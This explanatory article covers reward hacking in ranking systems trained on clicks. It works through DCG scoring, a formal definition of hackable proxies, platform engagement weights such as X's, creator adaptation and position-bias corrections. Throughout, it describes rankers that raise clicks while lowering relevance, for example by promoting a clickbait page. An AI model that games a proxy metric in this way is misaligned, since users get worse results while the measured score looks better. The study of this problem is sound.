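# Reward hacking in ranking systems trained on clicks

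## How rankers learn from clicks, and what reward hacking means here

Search engines, social media feeds and online shops order what they show with a ranker, a model that sorts items for a query or a user. Many rankers learn largely from clicks. The company records which results people click, trains a new version of the model on that record and releases it to users, whose clicks are then used to train the next version. But people click what they happen to see, which depends on where an item appeared, how it looked and what the previous ranker put on the page. A ranker trained to get clicks can therefore get more of them while its results get worse. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores higher on the measure it optimises while doing worse on the objective behind that measure.

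The objective here is relevance, meaning how well an item gives the person what they wanted. Logs don't record relevance directly, so in experiments researchers usually approximate it with grades from human judges. A proxy is a measurable signal that a system optimises in place of relevance, and the most familiar one is the click.

### The ranking pipeline

When someone types "descale kettle" into a search engine, a fast first stage called candidate retrieval pulls a manageable set of pages from an index built in advance, because running a compute-intensive model on every page on the web would take too long. The ranker then scores each candidate, and the engine displays the highest-scoring ones in order, often with images, maps or advertisements around them. The engine logs the query, the items it displayed, their positions and what the user did, and engineers train the next ranker on these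 logs. In a feed or a shop, the user's history may replace the query, but the stages are much the same.

A ranking system's policy is the rule it uses to choose a ranking. A policy may involve chance, such as occasionally swapping two results. The logging policy for a batch of clicks is the policy that was running when those clicks came in, and it determined which items users could click. Exposure is the share of user attention that a policy gives an item. The top result gets a lot, a result far down the list gets very little, and an item that candidate retrieval missed gets none, however good it is.

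Learning to rank, the field that studies ranking models, began with search results that experts graded by hand. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) explain that many practitioners moved away from this because expert grading is expensive, is infeasible in some applications, and may not match what users consider a good result. For example, a company can't hire outsiders to grade search results over people's private email. Records of user behaviour are also far more plentiful than expert grades. The Chinese search company Baidu released a research dataset with over 1.2 billion search sessions but only 397,572 expert-graded pairs of a query and a document. In the sample that Hager and colleagues drew from it for training, fewer than one in a thousand of the distinct queries also appeared among the graded ones, so user behaviour was the only evidence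 available for the rest.

### What Google does with clicks

Companies seldom publish how their rankers work, but Google's staff testified about Google Search in an antitrust case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described the system in the opinion that set remedies for Google's search monopoly. Google crawls trillions of pages, tries to keep spam and other worthless pages out of its index, and computes signals for the rest. Some signals are simple counts, such as how often people clicked a page after a particular query. Others come from deep-learning models. Google combines signals into further signals, and uses a handful of top-level ones to compute a page's final score.

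The two systems in the opinion most relevant here are Glue and Navboost. Glue is a very large log that records, for each search, the query and its language, the user's location and device, the results and other features on the page, and what the user did there, including clicks, hovers and time spent. Navboost is the part of Glue that aggregates queries and clicks on web results into what one witness called "just a giant table". Google trains Navboost on 13 months of user data, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to receive.

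The other system, RankEmbed, is a deep-learning model that matches queries to documents by meaning, even when a document lacks some of the query's words. Google trains it on a portion of 70 days of search logs, but still uses scores from human raters as well. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, RankEmbed needs a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and gives better results, and it helped especially with rare queries. A Google vice president testified that its later version needs retraining to reflect fresh data. Retraining is the last stage of the pipeline described above.

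This is good evidence that clicks shape a major search engine, since most of it comes from people who worked on the system and from Google's own expert witness. It is weaker evidence of how much clicks count. The court found that Google builds its measures of page quality largely from sources other than user data, with links between pages as a key input. The opinion does not include the weights in the final score or show that Google trains its rankers simply to maximise clicks.

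The court did consider the data valuable enough to order Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, though not the models or the signals. Google appealed. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that no sharing had begun because the licence terms and privacy safeguards did not yet exist. Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, put the appeal hearing in January 2027. The European Commission took a similar view of the data by a different legal route. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival search engines anonymised ranking, query, click and view data from January 2027, according to IT-Online's *Europe requires Google to share data* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* explains that the shared data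 will include the position of each result but leave out Google's ranking algorithms, timestamps and rare queries. Leaving out rare queries may make the data much less useful to rivals, since the American court expected it to help most on those queries.

### Scoring a ranking

To say that a ranking got worse, one needs a score for rankings that does not come from clicks. The usual choice is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Human judges give each item a grade, and DCG adds up the grades after dividing each by a number that grows with the item's place in the list. If $g_i$ is the grade of the item in place $i$, then for a list of $n$ items

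$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A common variant replaces $g_i$ with $2^{g_i}-1$, which widens the gap between a good item and an excellent one. The divisors for the first three places are 1, about 1.585 and 2.

Take three pages for the kettle query. Page A is a thorough guide and has grade 2. Page B is a shop page with one useful tip, grade 1. Page C has the headline "The kettle mistake that could ruin your kitchen" and no help with descaling, grade 0. In the order A, B, C the score is

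$$\frac{2}{1}+\frac{1}{1.585}+\frac{0}{2}\approx 2.63$$

Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides a list's DCG by the highest possible DCG for the same items, so that scores are comparable between queries with many good pages and queries with few. The order A, B, C has the highest possible DCG for these pages, so its NDCG is 1. The order C, A, B has a DCG of $0+2/1.585+1/2\approx 1.76$ and an NDCG of about 0.67.

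DCG is itself a proxy for relevance. The judges can misread what users want, and the logarithm is a conventional estimate of how attention falls off down a page, which may differ greatly from the attention real users give each position. DCG's advantage here is that a ranker cannot raise it just by attracting clicks.

### When a proxy is hackable

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the phenomenon. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, which one can think of as the proxy and the true reward. The two are hackable relative to $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

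$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

That is, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If this is not true of any pair in the set, the proxy is unhackable over that set.

The kettle pages supply such a pair. Let $\pi$ show A, B, C and let $\pi'$ show C, A, B. Suppose that users always look at the first place, look at the second half the time and at the third a quarter of the time. Suppose also that a user who looks at a page clicks it with probability 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, whose headline is hard to resist. (All these numbers are invented for the example.) The expected clicks per search are then

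$$\pi:\; 0.4+0.5\times0.3+0.25\times0.6=0.70$$

$$\pi':\; 0.6+0.5\times0.4+0.25\times0.3=0.875$$

Going from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises clicks by a quarter and cuts DCG by a third. The pair meets the definition if expected clicks are the proxy and DCG is the true reward.

A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner, because the one omitted room is never worth more to the owner than a rewarded one. The click count in the example resembles the attic-only reward because it omits whether the page helped,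 which matters more than anything it includes.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, only trivial or fully equivalent rewards are unhackable, so restrictions on the set of policies become important later. Whether a given training run ends up worse is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite work in which proxy and true reward rise together for a while before the true reward collapses, and a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. A hackable proxy may therefore be useful up to a point, but anyone who monitors only the proxy will not see where that point is.

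Reward hacking can happen without anyone intending it. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean running a search process, such as stochastic gradient descent, that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with higher proxy reward. A model that just sorts pages by predicted clicks can hack its reward in this sense without any representation of what its designers wanted.

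### Three faults in learning from clicks

Discussions of click-trained rankers often conflate three problems that have different remedies: biased measurement, the gap between clicks and relevance, and the fact that the ranker produces its own data.

Measurement bias arises because a click rate reflects more than the item's appeal. Hager and colleagues list other influences, including the item's position, the items around it and the user's trust that the engine puts good results on top. If the old ranker put page B first and page A third, B's click rate is 0.30 and A's is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10, although users who look at both pages click A more often. Missing clicks are just as hard to interpret. More than half of the sessions in the Baidu sample had no clicks. A session without clicks might mean that the user found nothing good, or that the summary on the results page already answered the question.

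By itself this is an estimation error, like that of any survey with a skewed sample. It becomes reward hacking when a system optimises the estimate. A ranker that sorts by recorded click rate puts B above A, which scores better on the recorded rates but worse on DCG (about 2.26 for B, A, C against 2.63 for A, B, C). The problem gets worse with thousands of candidates, because sorting by an estimate puts the most overestimated items at the top. A good enough correction for position would remove this error.

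No such correction helps with page C, because its click rate of 0.6 among users who looked at it is already accurate but doesn't measure relevance. Hager and colleagues found something compatible with this on the Baidu data, where standard bias corrections reliably improved click prediction but did not consistently improve rankings as graded by expert judges. The experts may also differ from the users, so the result has more than one possible explanation. People easily confuse clicks with relevance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites an economic study that measured search quality by click-through rate, the share of people shown a link who click it, and estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. That increase may well reflect better results, but the click-through rate alone cannot establish it.

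The remaining fault would persist even if every click were a perfect sign of relevance and every position effect had been removed. A ranker learns from a log that covers only the pages the logging policy displayed. If a fourth page, D, is better than A but the old ranker never showed it, D has no clicks. A new ranker trained on clicks then has no evidence in D's favour and may well leave it out again, in which case the next log will have no clicks on D either. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. It can also cross from one company to another. A rival that trains on Google's shared data learns from what Google's logging policy displayed, so a page that Google hardly ever showed will have hardly any clicks in the rival's training set.

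## Choosing the user signal to optimise

The user behaviour that designers choose to count partly determines how far a click-trained ranker strays from relevance. Search engines, online shops and feeds log many behaviours besides clicks, and each is imperfect in a different way as a measure of whether an item helped the user.

### What each signal misses

| Signal | What it suggests | What it misses |
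|---|---|---|
| Click | The title or picture attracted the person | Whether the item delivered what it promised |
| Click followed by a long stay | The person did not leave at once | Quick answers, and long stays by people searching the page in vain |
| Watch or reading time | The item held the person's attention | Whether it was accurate or useful |
| Like | The person approved of the item | People who valued it without reacting, and how much anyone valued it |
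| Share | The person wanted others to see it | Private matters that nobody shares, and shares made in anger or mockery |
| Purchase | The person wanted it enough to pay | Regret and returns, and people who sensibly decided not to buy |
| Survey answer | The person's considered opinion | Everyone who did not answer |
| Hide or report | The person strongly disliked the item | People who were quietly disappointed, and reports meant to silence an opponent |

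People click before they see the page, so a click measures the appeal of the title more than the worth of the page. This is why page C, with its alarming headline, did so well in the kettle example. Counting only clicks followed by a long stay would exclude many clicks from people who opened page C and left in annoyance. It would also penalise some good pages. Someone who needs the ratio of vinegar to water can find it on page A in ten seconds, but they may spend two minutes on a page that puts it below a history of the kettle.

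As with the Baidu sessions that had no clicks, a click log alone does not show whether the results page answered a search or the user gave up. The user's next action may help, since someone who immediately rephrases the query probably did not find the answer. A company that treats every search without a click as a failure will train its ranker to prefer pages with uninformative summaries.

Surveys come closest to measuring what users value, but few people answer them. YouTube and Netflix have dealt with this trade-off in opposite ways. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, point out that YouTube reduced its reliance on views in favour of likes and dislikes to discourage clickbait titles. Netflix moved from ratings towards viewing behaviour because it had far more data on viewing.

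### How platforms combine signals

Most large platforms use several signals at once. For each item, a model predicts how likely this user is to click, like, share and so on, and the platform adds up the predictions after multiplying each by a weight:

$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j\,\hat p_j$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the predicted probability that the user will perform behaviour $j$, or the predicted amount for something like viewing time, and $w_j$ is the weight on that behaviour. According to leaked TikTok documents, the app's formula summed the predicted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, plus expected playing time, each with its own weight. The model learns the predictions from data, but employees usually set the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

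The best-documented weights belong to X, formerly Twitter. xAI's *X algorithm* (2026) describes its For You feed as a mixture of posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers, which a transformer model derived from Grok ranks together. In August 2026 X published a much larger part of the code. Its product head Keith Coleman told TechCrunch, in an interview that Slashdot excerpted, that outsiders could even run the ranker themselves. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied out the weights, including these:

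| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

An independent walk-through of the same code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives matching values for likes, replies, copied links, reports and viewing time. It also explains that the weights multiply predictions about what the person about to see the post will do, and that the formula doesn't count earlier reports or likes. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as many users had concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. If the model puts this person's chance of reporting the post at one in 100,000, the report term subtracts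 0.00234 from the score, while a 5 percent chance of a like adds 0.025. According to a comment in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the ranking. A weight thus reflects how often people do something as well as how much X cares about it, so the table doesn't directly show what X values.

The choice of weights can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose post A explains how to descale a kettle and post B says that anyone who puts vinegar in a kettle is an idiot. For one viewer, the model predicts these probabilities (all invented):

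| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

With X's August weights, and ignoring every other action, the scores are

$$A:\; 0.5\times0.10+5\times0.01-43.2\times0.001=0.0568$$

$$B:\; 0.5\times0.04+5\times0.05-43.2\times0.003=0.1404$$

Post B ranks first because people want to argue with it. With the same posts, viewer and predictions, post A (the explanation) would rank first if X lowered the weight on replies from 5 to 2. Post A would then score 0.0268 and post B −0.0096. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.9.

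X raises the reply weight to 20 for an original post when its author and the viewer follow each other, which would lift post B to about 0.89. X also adjusts scores after the sum. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and reduces the score of each further post by the same author, so a full list of weights isn't enough to determine the final order.

The weights also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after the company's first code release in 2023 that platforms adjust such weights often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, followed the later releases and found that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 after late November. The weight on a like grew proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like.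 Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of the sums unchanged, so an auditor should compare the ratios between weights.

In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that X's algorithm would focus more on reading time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes two changes, a ranking model that predicts viewing time more accurately and a retrieval model meant to find posts people will read to the end. X did not disclose how much influence either would have or whether every user already had them.

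Even a weight of 0.004 per second can matter, because viewing times in seconds are larger numbers than probabilities. An expected 30 seconds adds 0.12 to a score, as much as a 24 percent chance of a like and twice the total for post A above. Better predictions of viewing time could therefore rearrange feeds even if X left the weight alone. Users might not benefit, because a heated argument can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can, as IBTimes UK points out. Short posts are also easier to finish, so a retrieval model that looks for finished posts may favour them unless X corrects for length.

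### Three criteria for choosing weights

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Its staff later found that the weight on angry reactions had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Milli, Pierson and Garg, who recount this case, propose judging each behaviour on three properties before giving it a weight.

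The first property, value-faithfulness, measures how much more often people perform the behaviour on a better item than on a worse one. A better item is one the user would value more on reflection. People click on both good and bad items but mostly press "like" on good ones, so likes are more value-faithful than clicks. Noise is the random error in the model's prediction of the behaviour, which tends to be larger when the training data contain few examples. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to increase the behaviour without making the item better.

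The mathematical model has one user and two items, one of which is better. Let $\mathrm{VF}_j$ be the value-faithfulness of behaviour $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of the error in its prediction. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability that the better item comes first is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \mathrm{VF}_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the expected lead of the better item, and the denominator is the typical size of the error in that lead. Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user satisfy

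$$w_j\propto\frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

An invented example shows how much noise can matter. Suppose predicted survey answers have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and an error with standard deviation 0.6, because few people answer surveys. Predicted clicks have a value-faithfulness of only 0.2, but their error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by either signal alone puts the better item first 76 percent of the time. Weighting the signals by value-faithfulness alone gives surveys three times the weight of clicks and raises the figure to 78 percent. The formula gives clicks three times the weight of surveys and raises it to 84 percent.

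This result assumes that a behaviour favours the better item by a fixed amount. In the kettle example, users who look at both pages click A more often than B, so clicks have positive value-faithfulness for that pair. But users click C more often than A, so clicks have negative value-faithfulness for A and C, and no single weight on clicks suits both pairs. If a designer estimates an average over many pairs, the estimate will be positive and the ranker will still promote page C.

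Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used the six reactions available in 2017: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. Since nobody had measured how much users valued each link, they assumed a "love" reaction was worth one unit and every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". Each month they estimated the weights and used them to rank the next month's links, including only links with at least 100,000 views. They compared the formula's weights with weights that ignored noise and with Facebook's actual weights of 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction.

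The formula's weights gave the highest total value by this measure. The top links they produced also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's fact-checking partners, and came from higher-quality websites. The result on value is somewhat circular, because the researchers built the measure of value from the same reactions that the weights combine. The results on misinformation and website quality are more persuasive, because the researchers used neither to calculate the weights. But all of these results come from stored data, so no user saw the new rankings and no publisher could respond to them.

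### How far engagement can diverge from value

Clicks and plays record whether a person chose something, but hardly anything about how much they got out of it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models what a platform can lose as a result.

In the model, a user visits the platform repeatedly, and each time it shows them two items. Popular items give every user the same average utility, set to 1. Niche items give a utility of $(1-p)/p$ to a small fraction $p$ of users, called devotees, and −1 to everyone else, so the average over all users is zero. The user can also ignore both items, for an average utility of zero. Each option's utility varies randomly from visit to visit, and the user picks the best one each time. At first the platform doesn't know who the devotees are.

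Engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks an item, with later visits discounted by a factor $\delta$ per visit. Besbes and colleagues prove that if devotees are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing everyone two popular items forever. On each visit the user then picks an item with probability

$$\frac{2e}{1+2e}\approx0.845$$

and gets an expected utility of $\ln(1+2e)\approx1.86$.

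They compare this with a policy that begins by showing one popular and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a devotee. It keeps showing the mixture while the estimate is at least $p$ and switches to two popular items if it falls below $p$. Devotees almost always pick the niche item, so the platform can identify everyone else quickly.

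With $\delta=0.99$, the exploring policy loses 0.12 percent of engagement and raises user utility by 53.4 percent. A platform that counts only engagement on the current visit would lose 10.6 percent of it for a 29.3 percent gain in utility. The larger gain arises because, if one user in a hundred is a devotee, each devotee values a niche item at 99. Averaged over all users, this adds almost 1 to the utility of 1.86. The same discovery barely changes engagement, because devotees are few and already picked something on 84.5 percent of their visits.

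The size of the gain comes from an extreme assumption that devotees love niche items more in exact proportion to their rarity. Hardly anyone enjoys a niche film 99 times as much as a popular one. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions of utility, in which the platform did not know the utilities in advance. In many of these cases, showing only popular items still gained very little engagement and substantially reduced users' utility. The model shows that a platform can be close to the maximum on engagement and far from it on utility, but data are needed to measure how far real platforms fall short on utility.

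*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) is a preregistered audit of Twitter. In early 2023 the researchers recruited about 800 users, collected posts from each person's algorithmic and reverse-chronological feeds, and asked that person about them. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users reported that these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger and partisan hostility, but it may also have favoured posts that agreed with the user's politics.

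A more recent study of 715 X users found a similar gap with a different measure. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed each user on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then scored how well posts matched those values, using posts from the user's For You feed and from the feed of accounts the user follows. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into For You than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people's readiness to engage with things they disagree with.

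That explanation fits the weight X gives to replies. However, For You also includes posts from strangers, which may differ from posts by followed accounts even before ranking. A mismatch with someone's values is also weaker evidence of harm than the person's own opinion of the post, because people may be glad to have read something they disagree with. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the user's stated values, and Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo the user's tastes.

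### How creators respond

The examples so far assume the items are fixed, but creators notice what does well and change what they make. Milli, Pierson and Garg quote leaked Facebook documents describing research in which European political parties complained that a change to the ranking had forced them to be more negative. The parties believed the change was also pushing them towards more extreme policies. If they were right, the ranking weights affected politics even for people who never used Facebook.

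Milli and colleagues add this response to their model by letting each creator put effort into increasing each behaviour, for instance by writing a misleading title. Effort $e_j$ on behaviour $j$ lowers the creator's utility by $\tfrac12 a_j e_j^2$, where a higher $a_j$ means that the behaviour is harder to manipulate. In equilibrium, both creators put in effort proportional to $w_j/a_j$, so they concentrate on behaviours that have a high weight and are easy to manipulate. Because both put in the same effort, the order of their two items doesn't change. The best weights for the user are therefore the same as before, and the creators have wasted their effort. If the designers also care about creators, they should move weight towards behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

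The cancellation depends on both creators having the same costs. In practice, a creator with no scruples about misleading people can probably produce clickbait at lower cost, in which case the worse item may well rank first. The model also holds each item's quality fixed and leaves out any harm the clickbait itself does to the user.

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who choose both how much clickbait to use and how much quality to offer. Both raise engagement, but only quality benefits users, who won't consume an item they expect to get nothing from. Creators who use a lot of clickbait must therefore offer enough quality to make up for it. If clickbait becomes more expensive to produce, the average quality of what users consume can fall, because creators use less clickbait and have less to compensate for. Users need not be worse off, since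 they also put up with less clickbait, but cracking down on clickbait won't necessarily raise quality. In the same model, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random.

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated creators' adaptation with language models. Here the target was the ranking produced by a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the experiment concerns adaptation to a fixed ranker and includes no clicks. They took documents for 20 queries in each of six domains: retail, video games, books, web, news and debate. Then they repeated the following steps for 20 rounds:

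1. The ranker ordered the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model compared the top tenth of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and the number of sources, and picked the five features that best separated the two groups.
3. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rewrote about 29 percent of the remaining documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' averages, under instructions not to change or invent facts.

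A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness every five rounds. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to get slightly higher grades. In web search, the correlation between resemblance and grades fell from 0.202 to 0.095 after 20 rounds. It fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. To check whether rewriting alone was responsible, Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in three domains with randomly chosen targets. In news, the correlation fell by 0.036 with random targets, compared with 0.104 with the winners' features. In retail and debate, it did not fall with random targets.

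This is what one would expect if documents acquired the features of good documents without becoming better. The features became less useful as evidence of quality, but the documents did not get worse on average. Mean quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. The original correlations were also weak, and real creators would probably adapt more slowly than the simulated ones did, because they would have noisier information about what the ranker favours.

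Platforms can respond by withholding the reward for manipulation. Mick reports that X labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X, a post labelled as reply bait gets no points for predicted replies. This would remove 0.25 from the score of post B above and put the kettle guide first. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that X had turned the penalty on. Such labels also give creators who want replies an incentive to ask for them in ways that the labelling model does not recognise.

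### When engagement is good evidence of value

Engagement is still a useful signal, because people usually choose things for a reason. Even the exploring policy of Besbes and colleagues, which is meant to raise utility, learns who loves niche items from users' choices alone. In the survey example above, a ranker that ignored clicks would put the better item first 76 percent of the time instead of 84. Stated preferences also have defects, because people may give the answer they think they ought to give, or may be wrong about what they will enjoy.

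Engagement is most informative when people can judge an item before acting on it. Buying the same coffee for the fifth time is better evidence of preference than clicking on an unfamiliar headline, because the buyer already knows the product and the reader is guessing. For a similar reason, actions that take more effort are better evidence than those that take less, although effort doesn't guarantee approval, since an angry reply takes more effort than a like.

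Comparisons between similar items are also safer. If two guides to descaling a kettle have equally sober titles, the one that gets more clicks from users who look at both is probably more relevant. If one has a sensational title, the title alone may explain the difference in clicks. This suggests that a platform should not assume a weight that works for recipes will work for politics, where the Twitter audit found that users did not prefer the algorithm's selections.

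A designer can test these conditions by asking a random sample of users about items they engaged with and items they saw and skipped, separately for each kind of content. If predicted engagement ranks the items in much the same order as the users' answers do, it is a reasonable signal for that content. The designer would have to repeat the survey after creators have adapted to the new weights, because their adaptation can weaken the agreement.

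## Correcting clicks for position bias

An item gets more of whatever behaviour a designer counts when it is near the top of the page, because more people see it there. Researchers call this position bias and have derived corrections that fully remove it on average, provided that users behave as the correction assumes and the company knows how attention declines down the page.

### What people look at and what they click

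*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eyes of students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Attention dropped faster after the second result, and again around the sixth or seventh, where most students had to scroll.

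The first result might have received extra clicks only because Google had put the better result first. To test this, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants, reversed the whole page for others, and had judges compare the results' relevance. In some searches with swapped results, the second result was more relevant and the participant clicked exactly one of the top two. Ten of those clicks went to the first result and seven to the second. When the more relevant result was on top, it got 15 of 16 such clicks. Participants responded to relevance but also favoured the top result because of its position. Joachims and colleagues attributed this preference for the top position to trust in Google and called it trust bias.

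Only five participants in the swapped group gave usable eye-tracking data, so the sample is small. The reversed pages also show that people don't click the top result blindly. On those pages, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

One early remedy was to use clicks only to compare results. If someone clicks the third result and skips the second, they probably preferred the third. In the first phase of the study, such comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8 percent of the time, not far below the 89.5 percent agreement between judges. But every such comparison favours a lower item over a higher one, so a ranker trained on these comparisons alone tends to reverse the old ranking, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. They proposed keeping all the clicks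 and weighting them, which requires a model of how position affects clicking.

### The position-based and cascade models

The position-based model assumes that a user clicks an item if they examine it and find it relevant, and that the chance of examining it depends only on its place. For item $d$ in place $k$,

$$P(\text{click}\mid d,k)=p_k\,r_d$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the user examines place $k$, and $r_d$ is the probability that a user who examines item $d$ clicks it. The kettle example already used this model, with $p_1=1$, $p_2=0.5$ and $p_3=0.25$.

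Papers on click models usually call $r_d$ "relevance". *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) more carefully calls it "perceived relevance". Page C, for instance, is useless but has an $r$ of 0.6.

The cascade model assumes that users read from the top, click the first item that appeals to them and leave. The probability of a click in place $i$ is then

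$$P(\text{click in place } i)=r_i\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-r_j)$$

so an item's clicks depend on what stands above it. Suppose page A, with an $r$ of 0.4, is second. Below page C it gets 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16 clicks per search. Below a dull page with an $r$ of 0.1 it gets 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The position-based model uses the same $p_2$ in both cases. With $p_2=0.5$, it would estimate page A's appeal at 0.32 from one set of clicks and 0.72 from the other.

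*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested four explanations of position bias by perturbing a major search engine's rankings and recording how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks near the top, while simple models in which attention decays with position fitted poorly. But a strict cascade cannot be right, because it allows only one click per search and assumes people don't look past the result they click. In Hager and colleagues' Baidu sample, 13 percent of sessions had at least two clicks, and in the eye-tracking study, people who clicked the first result had already looked at the second 57 percent of the time.

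Chapelle and Zhang relaxed the cascade model so that users may keep reading after an unsatisfying click or give up before finding a good page. Their model gives each page one probability of attracting a click and another of satisfying the person who clicked, and multiplies the two to estimate the page's actual relevance. They fitted the model to 58 million search sessions and tested how well it predicted a page's click rate in first place from its clicks in other positions. It predicted this more accurately than both the position-based model and the plain cascade model.

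In principle, a model like this could identify page C as attractive but unsatisfying. But the log does not record satisfaction, so the model has to infer it from whether people go on to click something lower down. Someone who opens page C and gives up searching leaves much the same record as someone who found the answer there.

### Weighting clicks by inverse propensity

Despite Craswell and Taylor's result, most corrections start from the position-based model because it needs only one number for each place. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) still describes the model as foundational. The number for place $k$, written $p_k$, is the propensity of an item that the logging policy put there. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each click by its propensity, so a click in a place that a quarter of users examine counts as four clicks.

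Suppose an engineer wants to score a new ranking $y$ using clicks on an old one. Let $\lambda_y(d)$ be the weight that the chosen metric gives to item $d$'s place in the new ranking, such as the $1/\log_2(i+1)$ in DCG. Let $k(d)$ be the item's place in the old ranking, and let $c_d$ be 1 if the user clicked it and 0 otherwise. The IPS estimate from one search is

$$\hat V(y)=\sum_d \lambda_y(d)\,\frac{c_d}{p_{k(d)}}$$

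The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because the propensity cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(y)]=\sum_d \lambda_y(d)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[c_d]}{p_{k(d)}}=\sum_d \lambda_y(d)\,\frac{p_{k(d)}\,r_d}{p_{k(d)}}=\sum_d \lambda_y(d)\,r_d$$

The last expression is the score the engineer would calculate if every user examined every item. Training then means looking for the ranker with the best estimated score over all logged searches.

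When the old ranker put page B first and page A third, their click rates were 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing these rates by their propensities, 1 and 0.25, gives 0.30 for page B and 0.40 for page A, which correctly puts page A ahead. The same correction gives page C, the clickbait, its full 0.6, so it still ranks above both.

Only clicked items contribute to the sum, so the method does not require deciding whether a user disliked an unclicked item or never saw it. It also does not need repeated queries, which matters for searches of private email or rare questions. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel compared the method with a ranker trained on uncorrected clicks on a working search engine. The ranker trained with the correction won 95 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102.

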